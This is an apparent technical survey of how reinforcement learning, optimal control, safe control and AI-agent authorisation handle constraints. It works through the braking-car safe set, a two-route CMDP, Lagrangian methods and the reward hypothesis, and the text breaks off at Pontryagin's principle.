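# How reinforcement learning, optimal control, safe control and decision-centred AI handle constraints and admissible actions

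## The common problem: acting well within limits

Constrained sequential decision-making concerns systems that act repeatedly, where each action affects the situation in which the next one is taken and some outcomes are off limits. For example, a car with automatic braking must avoid hitting a wall, a computer-controlled chemical reactor must stay below a maximum pressure, and a software agent that pays a company's invoices must stay within a spending limit. Each system must also do its job well within those limits.

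Several technical fields work on this problem. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) traces reinforcement learning (RL) to artificial intelligence and psychology, and optimal control to control theory and applied mathematics. RL methods find good behaviour largely by trial and error, while optimal control computes it from a model of the system. Safe control, a branch of control engineering, puts safety before performance. More recently, researchers who build agents on large language models have met the same problem, and some propose a separate component that decides which actions may go ahead. These groups share much of their mathematics and vocabulary, but researchers use the word "admissible" to mean quite different things.

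### States, policies and the Bellman equation

The *state* is the list of variables that describe the system at one moment. For a car heading towards a wall, the distance left and the speed are enough. The *action* is whatever the system can set, such as how hard to brake. The *dynamics* are the law that turns a state and an action into the next state. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) presents the two fields' versions of this law side by side. In RL the next state is a random draw, with probabilities that depend on the state and the action. Control engineers more often write the next state as a fixed function of the state and the action, plus a disturbance term for outside influences. The difference is mostly notation, but it tends to lead RL towards guarantees about averages and control towards guarantees about the worst disturbance.

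A *policy* is a rule that maps the available information to an action; control engineers also call it a controller or a feedback law. Comparing policies requires a score. RL researchers assign each step a *reward* and maximise the total, while control engineers assign each step a *cost*, which is a reward with its sign changed, and minimise the total. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), for instance, sets a braking car's cost at each step to the square of its deceleration, so gentle braking scores better than hard braking. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected total reward from each state onward if the policy chooses every action. Totals over an endless future can be infinite, so a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, usually shrinks later rewards more.

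The best achievable value satisfies an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman derived from his principle of optimality: whatever the first action was, the remaining ones must be the best possible from the state it led to. In RL notation the equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where r is the reward for this step, s′ is the next state, and E takes the average over the chances in the dynamics. The best total from here is the largest available sum of what one step earns and what the best continuation earns after it.

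A car with ten brake settings and twenty decisions ahead has 10²⁰ possible braking sequences. With the equation, a computer doesn't have to check them all. It can work backwards from the last decision, comparing ten options at a time in each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as turning one problem in N dimensions into N problems in one dimension. If there is no last decision, the computer can start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side to get a new V, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, at most about half a percent of the error remains after fifty rounds.

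Optimal control rests on the same equation. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

J(x) = min over u in U(x) of [ g(x, u) + α · J(f(x, u)) ]

with x for the state, u for the action, g for the cost, f for the dynamics and α for the discount. Turn costs into rewards and the minimum into a maximum, and the two lines coincide, apart from the average over chance. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the translation term by term. What separates the fields is what they take as known. Optimal control usually starts from a model of the dynamics. Without a model nobody can evaluate the right-hand side directly, and learning to act well anyway is the central problem of RL.

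### Limits on actions, limits on states

In Bertsekas's version, U(x) is the set of actions available in state x. For example, a brake has a maximum force, and a valve opens only so far. Such limits are easy to respect because the minimisation considers only the available actions. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that any policy can meet them by clamping, which replaces a command outside the range with the nearest value inside it.

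A *state constraint* is a limit on where the system may be. For example, a car must not be inside a wall, and in an example from Hobbs and colleagues, two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart. The controller affects the state only through its actions, often with a delay, so satisfying a state constraint requires foresight. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet violated the constraint, but with braking of 5 m/s² it would need about 200 metres to stop.

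Yang and colleagues call the general problem the infeasibility phenomenon. A policy meets the constraint for several steps, then reaches a state from which no action can meet it. Checking each step individually does not prevent this, because the mistake was made earlier. Bertsekas notes that planning with state constraints may therefore require first shrinking the set of states to those from which control can keep the system within the constraints. Finding this smaller set is a separate and usually laborious problem, ordinarily solved before the system starts running.

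### The braking car

In the car example, suppose the car is at distance d from the wall and moving towards it at speed v. The action is the braking deceleration u, which can range from 0 (coasting) to b = 5 m/s². The car cannot speed up or reverse. The state constraint is that d must not fall below zero.

Under full braking the speed reaches zero after v/b seconds. The average speed over that time is v/2, so the car covers v²/(2b) metres. No other use of the brake stops it in a shorter distance. A car closer than that will hit the wall whatever anyone does next, and a car at that distance or farther can still stop. The states from which the car can avoid the wall are therefore exactly those with

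d ≥ v²/(2b)

At 20 m/s, the car needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop with the brake fully on. If it is only 39 metres from the wall at that speed, it cannot avoid a collision. Even under full braking, it hits the wall about 3.4 seconds later at a little over 3 m/s. A monitor that checks only for collisions would detect no problem until then.

Delay in braking matters so much because the car cannot regain lost spare distance, d − v²/(2b). Under braking u, this distance changes at the rate −v(1 − u/b), which is never positive. While the car is moving, the rate is zero only under full braking, so the car must brake as hard as it can to keep the spare distance it has.

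Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works the same example for a robot that can also back away from the wall. This adds to the safe set every state in which the robot is outside the wall and not approaching it. Yang and colleagues use this standard example with brakes twice as strong and decisions every tenth of a second. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares what a learning method has found with the stopping boundary, which is a useful reference because it can be worked out by hand.

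Two kinds of action now come apart. An action is *permitted* if it meets the limits that apply at this step, whatever follows. It is *safe* if, after it, some policy can still meet every constraint from then on. Suppose the car picks a braking level once a second and holds it for that second. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, coasting is permitted: a second later the car is 30 metres from the wall and has touched nothing. But it is still moving at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres, so coasting was not safe. Braking at 2 m/s² is not safe either. It leaves the car at 31 metres and 18 m/s, where stopping takes 32.4 metres. The lowest safe level is about 2.35 m/s². The same calculation at other distances gives:

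| Distance from the wall, at 20 m/s | Permitted braking (m/s²) | Safe braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| 50 m | 0 to 5 | 2.35 to 5 |
| 45 m | 0 to 5 | 3.63 to 5 |
| 40 m | 0 to 5 | 5 only |
| 39 m | 0 to 5 | none |
| 19 m | 2 to 5 | none |
| 17 m | none | none |

Between 60 and 40 metres from the wall, the safe choices narrow to one, while the permitted choices stay the same. A check that looks only one second ahead rules nothing out until the car is less than 20 metres from the wall, about 20 metres after it could last have avoided a crash.

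### Sets that a system need never leave

Whenever the car satisfies d ≥ v²/(2b), some action ensures that it still does at the next step. Control theorists call a set of states with this property *controlled-invariant*. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) defines it as a set in which every state has an available action whose next state is also in the set. A system that starts in the set and takes such an action at every step stays there forever. If the set contains no failure state, the system never fails.

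There are many such sets for the car. The states in which it stands still in front of the wall form one, though not a useful one. Another consists of all states from which braking at 3 m/s² would be enough. It excludes a car at 20 m/s and 60 metres, even though harder braking would stop that car in time. A plausible rule can fail to define such a set. For example, a rule of staying at least two seconds from the wall requires 40 metres at 20 m/s, which is the distance the car needs to stop. But at 30 m/s the rule allows 60 metres where the car needs 90, so the set contains states from which the car cannot avoid leaving it.

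The *maximal safe set*, also called the viability kernel, is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state. Derajić distinguishes it from the larger set of states that merely satisfy the constraint now. The states in the larger set but outside the maximal safe set are the inevitable collision states, where the system has not yet hit an obstacle but can no longer avoid doing so. A designer can use a smaller controlled-invariant set without losing safety, but the system must then avoid some states from which it could have stayed safe.

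The safe set depends on the model used to compute it. If a wet road halves the available braking, the stopping distance at 20 m/s doubles to 80 metres. A car that relies on the dry-road set will then hit the wall, even though its safety condition was satisfied until it began to brake. Hobbs and colleagues note more generally that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from that model. One remedy is to require that the set remain safe under every disturbance within stated bounds, but this makes the set smaller, and the bounds still have to be right.

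Bertsekas mentions a simpler alternative to working out the reachable states, which is to drop the state constraint and add a penalty to the cost. How well this works depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the car starts 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and braking adds u² per second to the cost, with no discount. Any way of stopping in time has a cost above 70, so if the penalty for hitting the wall is 50, the optimal policy is never to brake. A larger penalty fixes this case. An infinite penalty fixes every case, because the optimal cost is then infinite in exactly those states from which the car must crash and finite throughout the maximal safe set, so the safe set can be read from the value function. If the penalty is finite, the value function reflects a trade-off between braking and crashing, and somebody has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

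### What "admissible" means

Whether the car at 50 metres and 20 m/s may coast for another second depends on whose definition of "admissible" one picks up.

In classical optimal control, "admissible" describes only the inputs. Hobbs and colleagues and Derajić both define admissible controls as those within the actuators' limits, and Bertsekas defines admissible policies as those that choose controls from U(x). Coasting is admissible in this sense at 50 metres, and would be even at one metre. Yang and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, under which an action is admissible if the next state satisfies the constraint. They note that an action can pass this test even when a later violation is already certain. This is the sense of "permitted" used above, and coasting at 50 metres also meets it.

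In adaptive dynamic programming, a family of methods that improve a policy round by round from data, "admissible" has its own meaning. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, define an admissible policy as a continuous one that applies no control at the target state and brings the system stably to that state at finite total cost. Policy iteration, a standard method in this family, needs to start from such a policy to converge. But an admissible policy can still violate constraints. If the target is standing still, a policy that always brakes at a tenth of the current speed, so at 2 m/s² when the car is doing 20 m/s, is admissible because it brings the car to rest at finite cost. From 20 m/s, however, it needs 200 metres to do so, and the car would hit any wall closer than that. Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly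 treat constraint satisfaction as a further requirement.

In safe control, admissibility depends on the states an action can lead to. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines an action as safe in a given state if every next state that can occur lies in the maximal safe set, and a policy as admissible if it picks only safe actions. Coasting at 50 metres is not safe under this definition. Where the dynamics involve chance, one possible next state outside the set disqualifies an action, however improbable that state may be.

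Writers on the governance of AI agents use *admissible* differently, to mean *authorised*. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's admissible action set as the actions that pass every check on identity, tools, data, budget, output, human approval and audit records, and whose estimated risk stays under a ceiling. Its example is an audit agent that reads invoices and queries a company's accounts. The agent may need a person's approval before it can record a high-value exception. A concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), also addresses authorisation for agents.

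Whether an action is authorised and whether it is safe are separate questions. A payment can pass every check and still leave a firm unable to meet next week's wages, and an agent can make a harmless payment without authority. Tripathi and colleagues' gate allows any action that satisfies the rules as written, but they do not claim that the rules are complete. It is therefore best to use "admissible" as the general term for whatever an approach allows, and "permitted", "safe" and "authorised" for the specific senses.

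### Four positions

Most work on constraints in reinforcement learning uses the constrained Markov decision process, where the policy maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total of violations under a set limit. For the braking car, that means allowing a tolerable rate of collisions over many approaches. Optimal control includes the limits in the optimisation. Its main tool for this, model predictive control, solves a short constrained planning problem at every step and carries out only the first action of the plan. Safe control aims to keep the system in a controlled-invariant set, often with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead out of the set. Optimal control and safe control are closely related. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the same invariant set can be used as a constraint in the control problem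 or in a filter that is independent of the policy.

The decision-centred position comes from work on language models. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, objects that many current systems use one model call to assess the situation, choose what to do and produce the output, which makes it hard to trace a failure to any of the three. Sun proposes an explicit decision layer that takes estimates and hard limits as input and selects a feasible action, often by maximising a utility. This is formally close to Bertsekas's minimisation over U(x), but the actions are things like answering, asking a clarifying question or calling a tool, and no equation of motion connects one step to the next.

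The main disagreement is whether a limit should hold on average or on every run. Oh and colleagues object to expected-cost budgets because these can permit rare but catastrophic failures on individual runs, and they require a failure probability of exactly zero instead. Researchers also disagree about whether a separate filter makes a system worse at its task, and engineers about whether to solve for each action when it is needed or train a policy beforehand. A practical difficulty is finding the safe set. The car's takes three lines of algebra, but there is no such formula for a robot with a dozen state variables or a system whose dynamics nobody has written down. It is also an open question how much of a guarantee based on braking distances still holds when the actions are emails, database queries and payments.

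## Reinforcement learning: limiting expected cost

The stopping distances in the braking example came from a formula that required the car's maximum braking. Nobody has such a formula for a walking robot whose feet slip in ways that are hard to model. A designer can still list the states to avoid, but *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) points out that such a list does not show which actions keep the next state safe when the transition probabilities are unknown. The learner has to discover which actions are safe by acting, in the same trials from which it learns the task.

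RL researchers therefore usually limit a quantity they can estimate from trials. If each crash has a cost of 1, a policy's expected cost per trip is its crash probability, and averaging the cost over many trips gives an estimate of it. Ten thousand trips under a policy that crashes 1% of the time produce about 100 crashes, give or take 10, so the estimate is typically off by about a tenth of a percentage point. No number of trips can establish that the probability is exactly zero. After 10,000 trips without a crash, a true rate of 3 in 10,000 is still plausible. The best argument for limiting expected cost is that a designer without a model can check from data whether a policy meets the limit, but cannot check that it will never fail. The approach also requires little change to existing algorithms, since an algorithm that estimates expected reward can estimate expected cost in the same way.

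### Masks and penalties

The simplest methods restrict the actions directly. For actions on a continuous scale, RL researchers use clamping, which they usually call clipping. For a list of separate actions, they use *masking*, which sets the policy's probability for each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest to sum to one. If a car coasts with probability 0.5, brakes lightly with 0.3 and brakes fully with 0.2, masking out coasting raises the probabilities of light and full braking to 0.6 and 0.4.

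Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, makes the mask part of the decision problem, where it has the same role as U(x) in optimal control. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, uses a rule that also covers continuous actions. Like a safety filter, the rule replaces an inadmissible action with either the nearest admissible one or a fallback.

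A correct mask works before the system has learned anything, but somebody has to supply it. For the braking car, designing a mask that allows only safe actions requires knowing the stopping distance, which the learner doesn't know. Engineers who know it can train the policy with a safety filter in place, though researchers dispute how much this reduces performance.

A *penalty* requires less knowledge. The designer subtracts λ·c from the reward at every step, where c is the cost and λ a fixed weight, and then runs an ordinary RL algorithm. Choosing λ is the hard part. In the braking example, a crash penalty of 50 made it optimal never to brake. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) argues that tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because there is no simple relation between a weight and the cost the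 trained policy will incur. According to *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), when the tuning fails, the policy is either too cautious or keeps violating the constraint.

### A budget for the whole policy

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) the designer states how much cost is acceptable instead of what it is worth. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard treatment. The problem is

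maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where π is the policy, the sums run over all steps t, and d is the budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that this is often more convenient than shaping behaviour through the reward alone. They give the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product, which could damage itself or the factory, or hurt someone nearby, if it were free to try anything.

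The budget applies to the policy as a whole, so a CMDP allows every action in every state, except those a mask removes, as long as the policy stays within the budget. An "admissible" action is therefore not necessarily permitted or safe. For example, the car may coast at 40 metres and hit the wall if it does this rarely enough. Lin and colleagues object that an average spreads a momentary danger over the whole run, although a collision takes only one step.

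When there are few states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve a CMDP exactly by linear programming. The unknowns are x(s, a), the discounted share of time that the system spends in state s taking action a. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. The dynamics add only linear balance equations. For each state, the share of time spent there must equal the share from starting there plus the share from transitions into it. Once the program is solved, the policy's probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

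### A fast route and a slow one

Suppose a delivery vehicle chooses between two routes on each trip. The fast one earns 10 on average, but 5% of trips on it end in a crash. The slow one earns 6 and never leads to a crash. On average, at most 1% of all trips may end in a crash. If the vehicle takes the fast route with probability p, it earns 6 + 4p on average and crashes with probability 0.05p. The limit allows p up to 0.2, so the optimal policy takes the fast route on 20% of trips and earns 6.8. A policy that doesn't randomise has to take the slow route every time and earns 6.

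Now suppose the fast route is closed on half of all trips. Those trips never end in a crash, so the vehicle can take the fast route on 40% of the others and still crash on only 1% of trips overall. The best choice when the route is open therefore depends on how often it is closed. This can't happen in an ordinary decision problem, where a single policy is optimal from every starting state. Szepesvári lists the need to randomise and the dependence on where the system starts among the main differences between CMDPs and ordinary problems.

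Randomised policies can be hard to defend. Szepesvári notes that if chance determines what a website's customer sees or what a self-driving car does, people will ask who is accountable and how to explain the choice. But ruling out randomness can reduce the reward, and it can also make it harder to check whether the constraints can be met. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets them is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every large case. The check is easy for randomised policies with one constraint and one discount factor.

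### Turning the budget into a price

Most algorithms for CMDPs use the *Lagrangian*, which charges the policy for going over budget and credits it for staying under. For the two routes it is

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(0.05p − 0.01)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, acts as a price per crash. Collecting the terms in p gives 6 + 0.01λ + p(4 − 0.05λ). Below a price of 80 the bracket is positive, and the best policy always takes the fast route. Above 80 the slow route is always best.

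| Multiplier λ | Best policy | Crash rate | Highest value of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 5% | 10 |
| 60 | always fast | 5% | 7.6 |
| 79 | always fast | 5% | 6.84 |
| 80 | any mixture | 0 to 5% | 6.8 |
| 81 | always slow | 0 | 6.81 |
| 100 | always slow | 0 | 7 |

When the penalty is exactly 80, the two routes and every mixture of them score equally. No fixed penalty singles out the mixture with 20% fast trips. Even at 80, always taking the fast route scores as well as the optimal policy, although it crashes at five times the budgeted rate. The same difficulty arises in any CMDP whose solution has to randomise, because fixing λ leaves an ordinary decision problem with reward r − λc, and such a problem always has an optimal deterministic policy.

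Nobody knows the figure of 80 in advance, so *primal–dual* algorithms look for it during training. Each round has two parts. The algorithm first improves the policy for the current λ, and then measures the policy's cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the algorithm finds a best policy for the current λ in every round. For the first 20 rounds, that policy always takes the fast route. Its crash rate is four percentage points over the limit, so λ rises by 4 each round until it reaches 80. The algorithm then repeats a cycle in which one round of fast driving raises λ by 4 and four rounds of slow driving lower it by 1 each. Over the cycle, the vehicle takes the fast route in one round out of five, which is the optimal share, but no single round's policy is optimal. Stopping training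 at a random round in the cycle gives a needlessly slow policy with probability 4/5 and one that exceeds the crash limit with probability 1/5.

### What the zero duality gap guarantees

Primal–dual methods have a firm theoretical basis. For any λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as large as the best reward within the budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget is never penalised. Each entry in the last column of the table is therefore an upper bound on that reward. The lowest of these bounds is the *dual value*, here 6.8. The difference between the dual value and the best reward within the budget is the *duality gap*, which is zero for the two routes.

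Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for every CMDP with bounded rewards in which some policy meets all the constraints with room to spare. Expected reward and cost are not concave functions of the policy, and such problems often have a positive gap, so the result is not obvious. The proof shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget, which makes the gap zero. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares x(s, a) are an average of theirs, so its reward and costs are the same average of theirs. The graph of this function therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points.

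For the two routes, the curve is 6 + 80d for budgets d up to 5%. Its slope, 80, is the multiplier, so allowing one more percentage point of crashes raises the best reward by 0.8. The curve is linear only because the vehicle can mix the routes. If it had to stick to one, the best reward would stay at 6 for every budget below 5% and then jump to 10. The dual value at a 1% budget would still be 6.8, which is 0.8 above the best reward.

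For neural networks the gap is no longer exactly zero, but Paternain and colleagues bound it by an amount proportional to how badly the network can misrepresent a policy. They acknowledge that the usual networks don't fully meet the conditions for this bound, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent a policy that goes left with probability 0.2, right with probability 0.8 and never straight ahead.

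They also tested the theory on a small grid where an agent can reach its goal over an unsafe bridge or by a longer route over a safe one, and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the algorithm solved for the best policy in every round, the gap effectively vanished. When it made only one small policy improvement per round, the gap shrank more slowly. Both times, the agent learned to use the safe bridge. When the policy had to treat large blocks of the grid alike, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

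The theorem also assumes a single model of the dynamics, which the learner may not know. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the policy has to meet its constraint under every model in a range, such as models of a wet road and a dry road. The duality gap in this example is positive and disappears only when the range shrinks to one model.

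Even a duality gap of zero means only that the dual value equals the constrained optimum, which may not be enough to find a good policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers as the 2019 paper, proved that every optimal policy of the CMDP maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but that there may be many other maximisers. In its example, an agent moves between three places. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two of them, and otherwise as much time as possible at the third. Tossing a fair coin at each step solves the problem. No fixed weighting of the rewards leads the agent to this solution, because all policies tie at the only suitable weights. The 2019 paper had described the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent, but this is true only of their optimal values,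 not of their policies.

Szepesvári made a related criticism of most published methods, which change the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this made the policy swing between its extremes indefinitely. When the policy changed slowly and the multiplier quickly, the policy settled on the right mixture of actions, though only after worrying oscillations. The criticism is convincing for the final policy. The convergence result of Paternain and colleagues doesn't contradict it, because their result concerns the value of the dual problem.

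One remedy is to keep the policies from many rounds and average them, but storing a long series of neural networks is impractical. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose training a policy that takes λ as an additional input, and continuing to update λ while the system is in use. They prove that the long-run average cost then stays within the budget with probability one, and that the reward is close to optimal. In their test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements.

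If the method is applied to the two routes and updates λ after every trip, a crash raises λ by 0.99η and a trip without one lowers it by 0.01η. The vehicle therefore takes the fast route until it crashes, which happens after 20 trips on average, and then takes the slow route for about 80 trips until λ returns to its earlier value. It averages one crash in 100 trips and earnings of 6.8, as the theorem guarantees. But a company might find it hard to explain why its vehicles drive carefully only after an accident.

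Tomashevskiy also tracks the accumulated cost while the system runs, but divides the remaining budget over the remaining steps. If a run of 100 steps has a budget of 5 and has used 3 after 50 steps, each remaining step may cost at most 0.04. This turns a budget for the whole run into a limit that can rule out individual actions. In a simulated motorway merge, a system that combined this rule with limits adapted to the traffic had fewer violations than systems with fixed limits, and its reward was competitive. The method works only if some action meets the limit at each step.

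### Constrained Policy Optimization and its successors

In the two-route example, the vehicle exceeded its crash budget in each of the first 20 rounds of training, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep every policy during training close to the budget. Each update maximises the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within the budget and the new policy inside a *trust region* around the old one. This region contains the policies whose action probabilities differ from the old policy's by at most δ on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The trust region is necessary because the estimates come from data gathered under the old policy, and the more the new policy differs, the more often it visits states where those estimates are unreliable.

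Achiam and colleagues prove that after such an update the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from using the new policy for one action and then returning to the old one. The guarantee holds, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. A stricter version of the update would keep every policy within the budget, but Achiam and colleagues did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice. The case for CPO therefore depends largely on experiments in which it trained neural networks for simulated robot locomotion while enforcing the constraints.

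Later trust-region methods try to tighten this. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) changes the measure of distance between policies so that the trust region contains only policies within the budget. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents ACPO, which has worst-case bounds on lost performance and constraint violation.

Belouadah and colleagues return to the multiplier instead, partly because trust-region updates require costly matrix computations. They blame the oscillations of primal–dual training on delay: the multiplier is still low when violations begin and still high after they have stopped. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues had measured a similar delay in the three-place problem, where some 8,000 trial runs passed between the multiplier crossing its threshold and the policy changing. CSPO, the 2026 method, adds a correction that applies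 only while the policy is over budget. If g is the amount of the overrun, the algorithm trains the policy with the multiplier

λ + α · g / ‖∇g‖²

where ∇g measures how steeply the cost responds to changes in the policy, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Where the response is steep a small correction is enough, and where it is flat the policy needs a stronger push.

In the two-route example, the correction removes much of the problem caused by the tie. Suppose p is the only parameter and α = 1. At λ = 79, the plain Lagrangian is highest when the vehicle always takes the fast route. With the correction, the best share of fast trips is 25%, and it falls smoothly towards 20% as λ rises to 80, so training can settle near the right mixture. The correction can favour a mixture because it amounts to a penalty on the square of the *expected* overrun. No reward summed over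 steps can reproduce that penalty, so the argument that some deterministic policy is always among the best no longer applies.

Belouadah and colleagues prove that the correction does not change the original problem's solutions. For neural networks, they show only that training approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement. On navigation and locomotion benchmarks, CSPO got back within the budget faster than earlier primal–dual and penalty methods and earned more reward while within it.

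### Can a reward express every constraint?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives at each step. If this is true, a CMDP is convenient but not necessary, because some reward function could replace it. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended a closely related view in 2021. According to a critical reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), they held that a single reward can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that multi-objective methods solve only special cases. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) attributes much of the appeal of rewards to computational convenience, because they suit dynamic programming and therefore many existing algorithms.

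Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested the claim in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They proved that for some tasks no *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the latest experience, makes the right policies optimal. They also gave efficient algorithms that find such a reward whenever one exists. One task without such a reward is to take different actions in two states, no matter which action goes with which state. Adding information to the state makes a suitable Markov reward possible.

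Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over possible histories. A Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- *Completeness*: any two options can be compared.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in circles.
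- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues show that a CMDP can violate both independence and continuity, and the two-route example violates both. Always driving slowly is better than always driving fast, which exceeds the budget. Independence fails because this preference reverses when 80% of trips are slow in either case and the choice affects only the other 20%. Taking the fast route on those trips earns 6.8 within the budget, while taking the slow route earns 6. Continuity fails because no mixture of the optimal policy and always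 driving fast is exactly as good as always driving slowly. The optimal policy alone is better, but adding any extra fast driving exceeds the budget and makes it worse.

The critics are therefore right that a 1% budget can't be expressed as a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using the example of an animal that gathers food within a survival budget. The animal's best policy may have to randomise, whereas any single reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

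A defender can answer that the axioms describe rational preferences and the budget does not, since it is hard to justify accepting a crash rate of 1% but treating 1.01% as worse than never taking the fast route. On this view, someone who really valued avoiding a crash at 80 would be indifferent between the mixtures and wouldn't need a budget. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what is meant by goals and purposes.

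This answer works well for an agent's own values, but less well when the limit comes from outside, as when a regulator or an insurer sets a maximum crash rate that the company has to meet. For similar reasons, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) argues for representing the mission with the reward and the norm with a separate constraint. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward function excludes goals that people can't compare or measure on a common scale. A designer who refuses to trade injuries against delivery times therefore can't write a reward function that covers both.

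A stricter limit can be easier to express with a plain reward. If the crash budget is zero, any penalty above 80 makes the slow route the only optimal choice. But that threshold depends on the dynamics. If the fast route led to a crash on 2% of trips instead of 5%, the two routes would tie at a penalty of 200. A vehicle trained with a penalty of 100 would then always take the fast route, so the designer would have to raise the penalty, though the budget could stay the same.

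## Optimal control: putting the limits inside the optimisation

A model of the dynamics lets a computer predict what an action will do before the system takes it. Optimal control uses these predictions to solve a single problem, which is to find the course of action that minimises a cost function while meeting every limit. The limits are specified in advance, so nobody has to break one to find out where it is. The cost function contains all the trade-offs between competing aims, so an engineer can inspect them before the system moves.

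For the car at 50 metres and 20 m/s, with a cost of u² per second, a crash penalty of 50 made it optimal never to brake. Treating the wall as a constraint removes the need to choose a penalty. The lowest-cost way to stop in time is then to brake fully for about half a second and ease off steadily over the next seven seconds. This has a cost of 71 and brings the car to rest just at the wall. The solution also gives the rate at which relaxing the limit would lower the cost, about 1.4 for one more metre of room. The primal–dual methods of reinforcement learning have to search for such a rate during training.

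Optimising within limits also differs from optimising first and clamping afterwards. In an example from Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl's standard textbook, *Model Predictive Control* (2017), a number x changes by u at each step. The action u must lie between −1 and 1, and the aim is to keep both x and u small over two steps. From x = 2.5, the best actions without the limit are −1.5 and then −0.5, which clamping turns into −1 and −0.5. The best actions within the limit are −1 and −0.75, because the second action has to make up for the smaller first one.

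Kungurtsev, Naibei and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, make the strongest claim for models. They argue that comprehensive safety guarantees must come from outside statistical learning, because rare catastrophes leave too few samples to estimate their risk. In their view, learning methods can make such events much less likely but cannot rule them out.

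### Pontryagin's principle

In the 1950s the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues found conditions that an optimal path has to meet when the actions are bounded. Their method follows a single path and gives each state variable a price p, the rate at which the remaining cost rises with that variable. At every instant the optimal action minimises the *Hamiltonian*

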